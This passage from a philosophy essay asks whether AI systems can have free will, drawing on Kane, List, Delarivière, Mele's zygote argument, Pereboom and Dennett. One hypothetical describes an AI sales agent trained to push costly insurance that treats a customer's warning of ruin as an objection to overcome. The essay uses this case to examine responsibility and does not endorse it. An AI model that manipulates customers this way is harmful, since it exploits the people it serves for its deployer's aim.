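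Libertarians think free will requires some events to be undetermined, but they don't think randomness is enough. The libertarian Robert Kane imagines a woman on her way to an important meeting who sees someone being attacked. She is trying to make herself stop and help, and also trying to make herself go on, and nothing settles in advance which effort will succeed. Kane thinks she is responsible either way because she does something she was trying to do, for her own reasons. A model's random draw between "train" and "bus" would be comparable only if the model had its own reasons for each.

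Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that a language model has no free will. He holds that a free agent must take its actions as its own, be able to answer for them, and have thoughts that mean something to it. A thermometer's reading means something only to the people who use it, and Keshet thinks the same is true of a language model's words. He adds that models never learn from their own random draws, because in training they predict the next word of a text that people wrote. That is true of the first stage of training but not of reinforcement learning, which uses the model's own answers. Keshet's main objection depends instead on whether a model's internal states can mean anything to the model, which neither random draws nor success on new questions can settle.

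### Responding to reasons

Delarivière asks for more than List does. He thinks an agent has free will if it makes sense to hold it responsible, meaning that praise, blame and explanation are effective ways of changing what it does. The agent must therefore be able to recognise reasons, including moral ones, and act on them.

The system's responses also have to form a sensible pattern. In Delarivière's example, Matilda is dancing and won't stop for €100. She can still be responsive to reasons, because nobody has to act on every reason. But if she would stop for exactly €92.35 and for no other amount, her responses would lack such a pattern. We could discover this only by trying amounts she hadn't considered before, so new cases are useful evidence on his account. They can also expose what programmers call kludges, tricks that make a program look cleverer than it is, such as the ones Weizenbaum's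 imitation psychiatrist relied on.

Free will as Delarivière describes it requires learning, since an agent that couldn't learn couldn't change its behaviour when someone gave it a reason. The agent must also be able to evaluate its own conduct and revise the way it makes decisions. If an android stopped murdering people only because an engineer updated its software, the engineer wouldn't have held the android responsible. Current language models can often change their answers when someone explains why they should. Whether the explanation affects anything beyond that conversation depends on the model's memory and later training.

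*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) criticises List for failing to separate free will from functional autonomy, and warns that developers could try to evade responsibility by calling their machines free. On Delarivière's account, this would do little to excuse them. If a friend hands Lee Harvey Oswald a gun, knowing that he plans to shoot the president, the friend is responsible for his own part, but that doesn't reduce Oswald's responsibility. Similarly, a developer would remain responsible for releasing a dangerous system even if the system were responsible too.

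### Agents made to order

The philosopher Alfred Mele's zygote argument, which he published in 2006, challenges all these compatibilist accounts. A goddess called Diana lives in a deterministic universe and wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She creates a zygote, or fertilised egg, and arranges its atoms so that it will grow into a man called Ernie who will bring the event about. Ernie grows up to be rational and self-controlled. Thirty years later he thinks carefully, decides what is best and does exactly what Diana planned. The argument is:

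1. Because of the way Diana made his zygote, Ernie doesn't act freely.
2. In a deterministic universe, there is no relevant difference between Ernie's origin and anyone else's.
3. So nobody in a deterministic universe acts freely.

Mele doesn't take a side on whether compatibilism is true. Derk Pereboom, who doubts that anyone has the kind of free will that responsibility requires, reaches a similar conclusion through a series of cases. In the first, scientists control a man's reasoning from moment to moment. In the second, they program him at the start of his life, and in the third, his community trains him rigorously as a child. In the last, he grows up normally in a deterministic world. Pereboom finds no point in the series where the man becomes responsible.

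The second and third cases resemble AI training. Suppose an insurance company trains an AI agent to sell its most expensive policies. The agent answers questions it wasn't trained on, compares different ways of persuading each customer, and changes its approach when one fails. It plausibly meets List's three conditions, but the company chose its aim and trained it to pursue that aim. *Substantive Agency and Computational Non-Anticipability* (2026) draws a distinction that applies here. An act can come from an agent's own reasons and control mechanisms without the agent being the ultimate source of what happens, because earlier causes may already have determined it.

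Some compatibilists reject the first premise and say that Ernie acts freely. He reasons as well as anyone, nobody interferes with him, and he would have acted differently if he had seen a good reason to. A daughter whose parents raised her to become a doctor can choose medicine freely, even if they predicted her choice. Diana foresees more than any parent, but these compatibilists don't think her foresight takes away Ernie's freedom.

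Others reject the second premise, because most people don't owe their existence to someone who planned a particular action for them. Because its agent generalises, the insurance company can't foresee most of what the agent will say, so the agent isn't carrying out a detailed plan as Ernie is. But everything it says still serves the aim that the company chose. The maze mouse did have an aim that nobody had planned, but this didn't make it the author of that aim.

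Delarivière answers that people gradually form themselves by evaluating what they do and changing it. Nobody starts this process from nothing, but over time a person's actions come to reflect their own evaluations. He excuses a manipulated person only to the extent that the manipulation prevented them from responding to reasons or left them too little formed for their actions to count as their own. The insurance agent fails this test if it treats a customer's remark that the policy will ruin her as just another objection to overcome. If it could recognise the remark as a reason to stop selling and change its aim as a result, Delarivière would have a case for calling it free despite its origin.

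*Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* takes a different view, as its title indicates. If direct manipulation undermines agency itself, its victims don't meet List's first condition, so he can deny that they are free without adding a requirement about their history. He would then have to say which kinds of training count as direct manipulation.

### Aren't people trained too?

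People who think AI has free will sometimes compare its training with human experience. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People's choices come from applying what they learned in the past to new situations.
2. So do the choices of a trained system.
3. So either both have free will or neither does.

The comparison is a good answer to the claim that a system can't be free simply because training shaped it. By that standard, nobody who had parents or teachers would be free. Dennett makes a similar point about Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He says that congratulating its designers is like congratulating Kasparov's parents or teachers when he wins. The designers deserve some credit, but Deep Blue found the winning moves. Delarivière uses the example against the objection, which goes back to Lovelace, that computers can't originate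 anything. He accepts that Deep Blue was the source of its moves, but not that it was morally responsible.

The comparison is a much weaker argument for free will in AI. Two things can share one feature and differ in another that matters, so the argument works only if human freedom consists entirely in responding flexibly to new situations. Dennett comes closest to accepting this premise, since he regards free will as an evolved capacity for dealing flexibly with complex environments. But he also expects free will to support moral responsibility. List adds the requirements of alternatives and control, and Delarivière adds an ability to respond to moral reasons. Keshet requires that an agent can recognise its actions as its own, while *The Refutation of Compatibilism and Soft Determinism* (2024) connects free agency with having a living, conscious body.

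List thinks consciousness is a separate matter from free will, because free will as he defines it can be described from the outside. Many people seem to disagree. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* cites research in which people credited robots with free will only if they assumed the robots were conscious. This is evidence about the ordinary concept of free will, but ordinary opinion could be mistaken about what free will requires.

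Addiction gives a reason to reject the hidden premise that flexible generalisation makes a system free, and this reason doesn't depend on any view about machines. An addict who moves to an unfamiliar city may be resourceful in finding a dealer, raising money and hiding the habit from new colleagues. She applies past experience to new situations as flexibly as anyone. Yet addiction is a standard example of reduced freedom, because she may keep using even when she sees overwhelming reasons to stop and wants to act on them.

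Someone who denies that people have free will can accept the comparison and conclude that neither people nor machines are free. A defender of AI who wants to conclude that both are free has to show that the system shares whatever makes people free. The addict's resourcefulness suggests that skill in new situations is not what makes people free.
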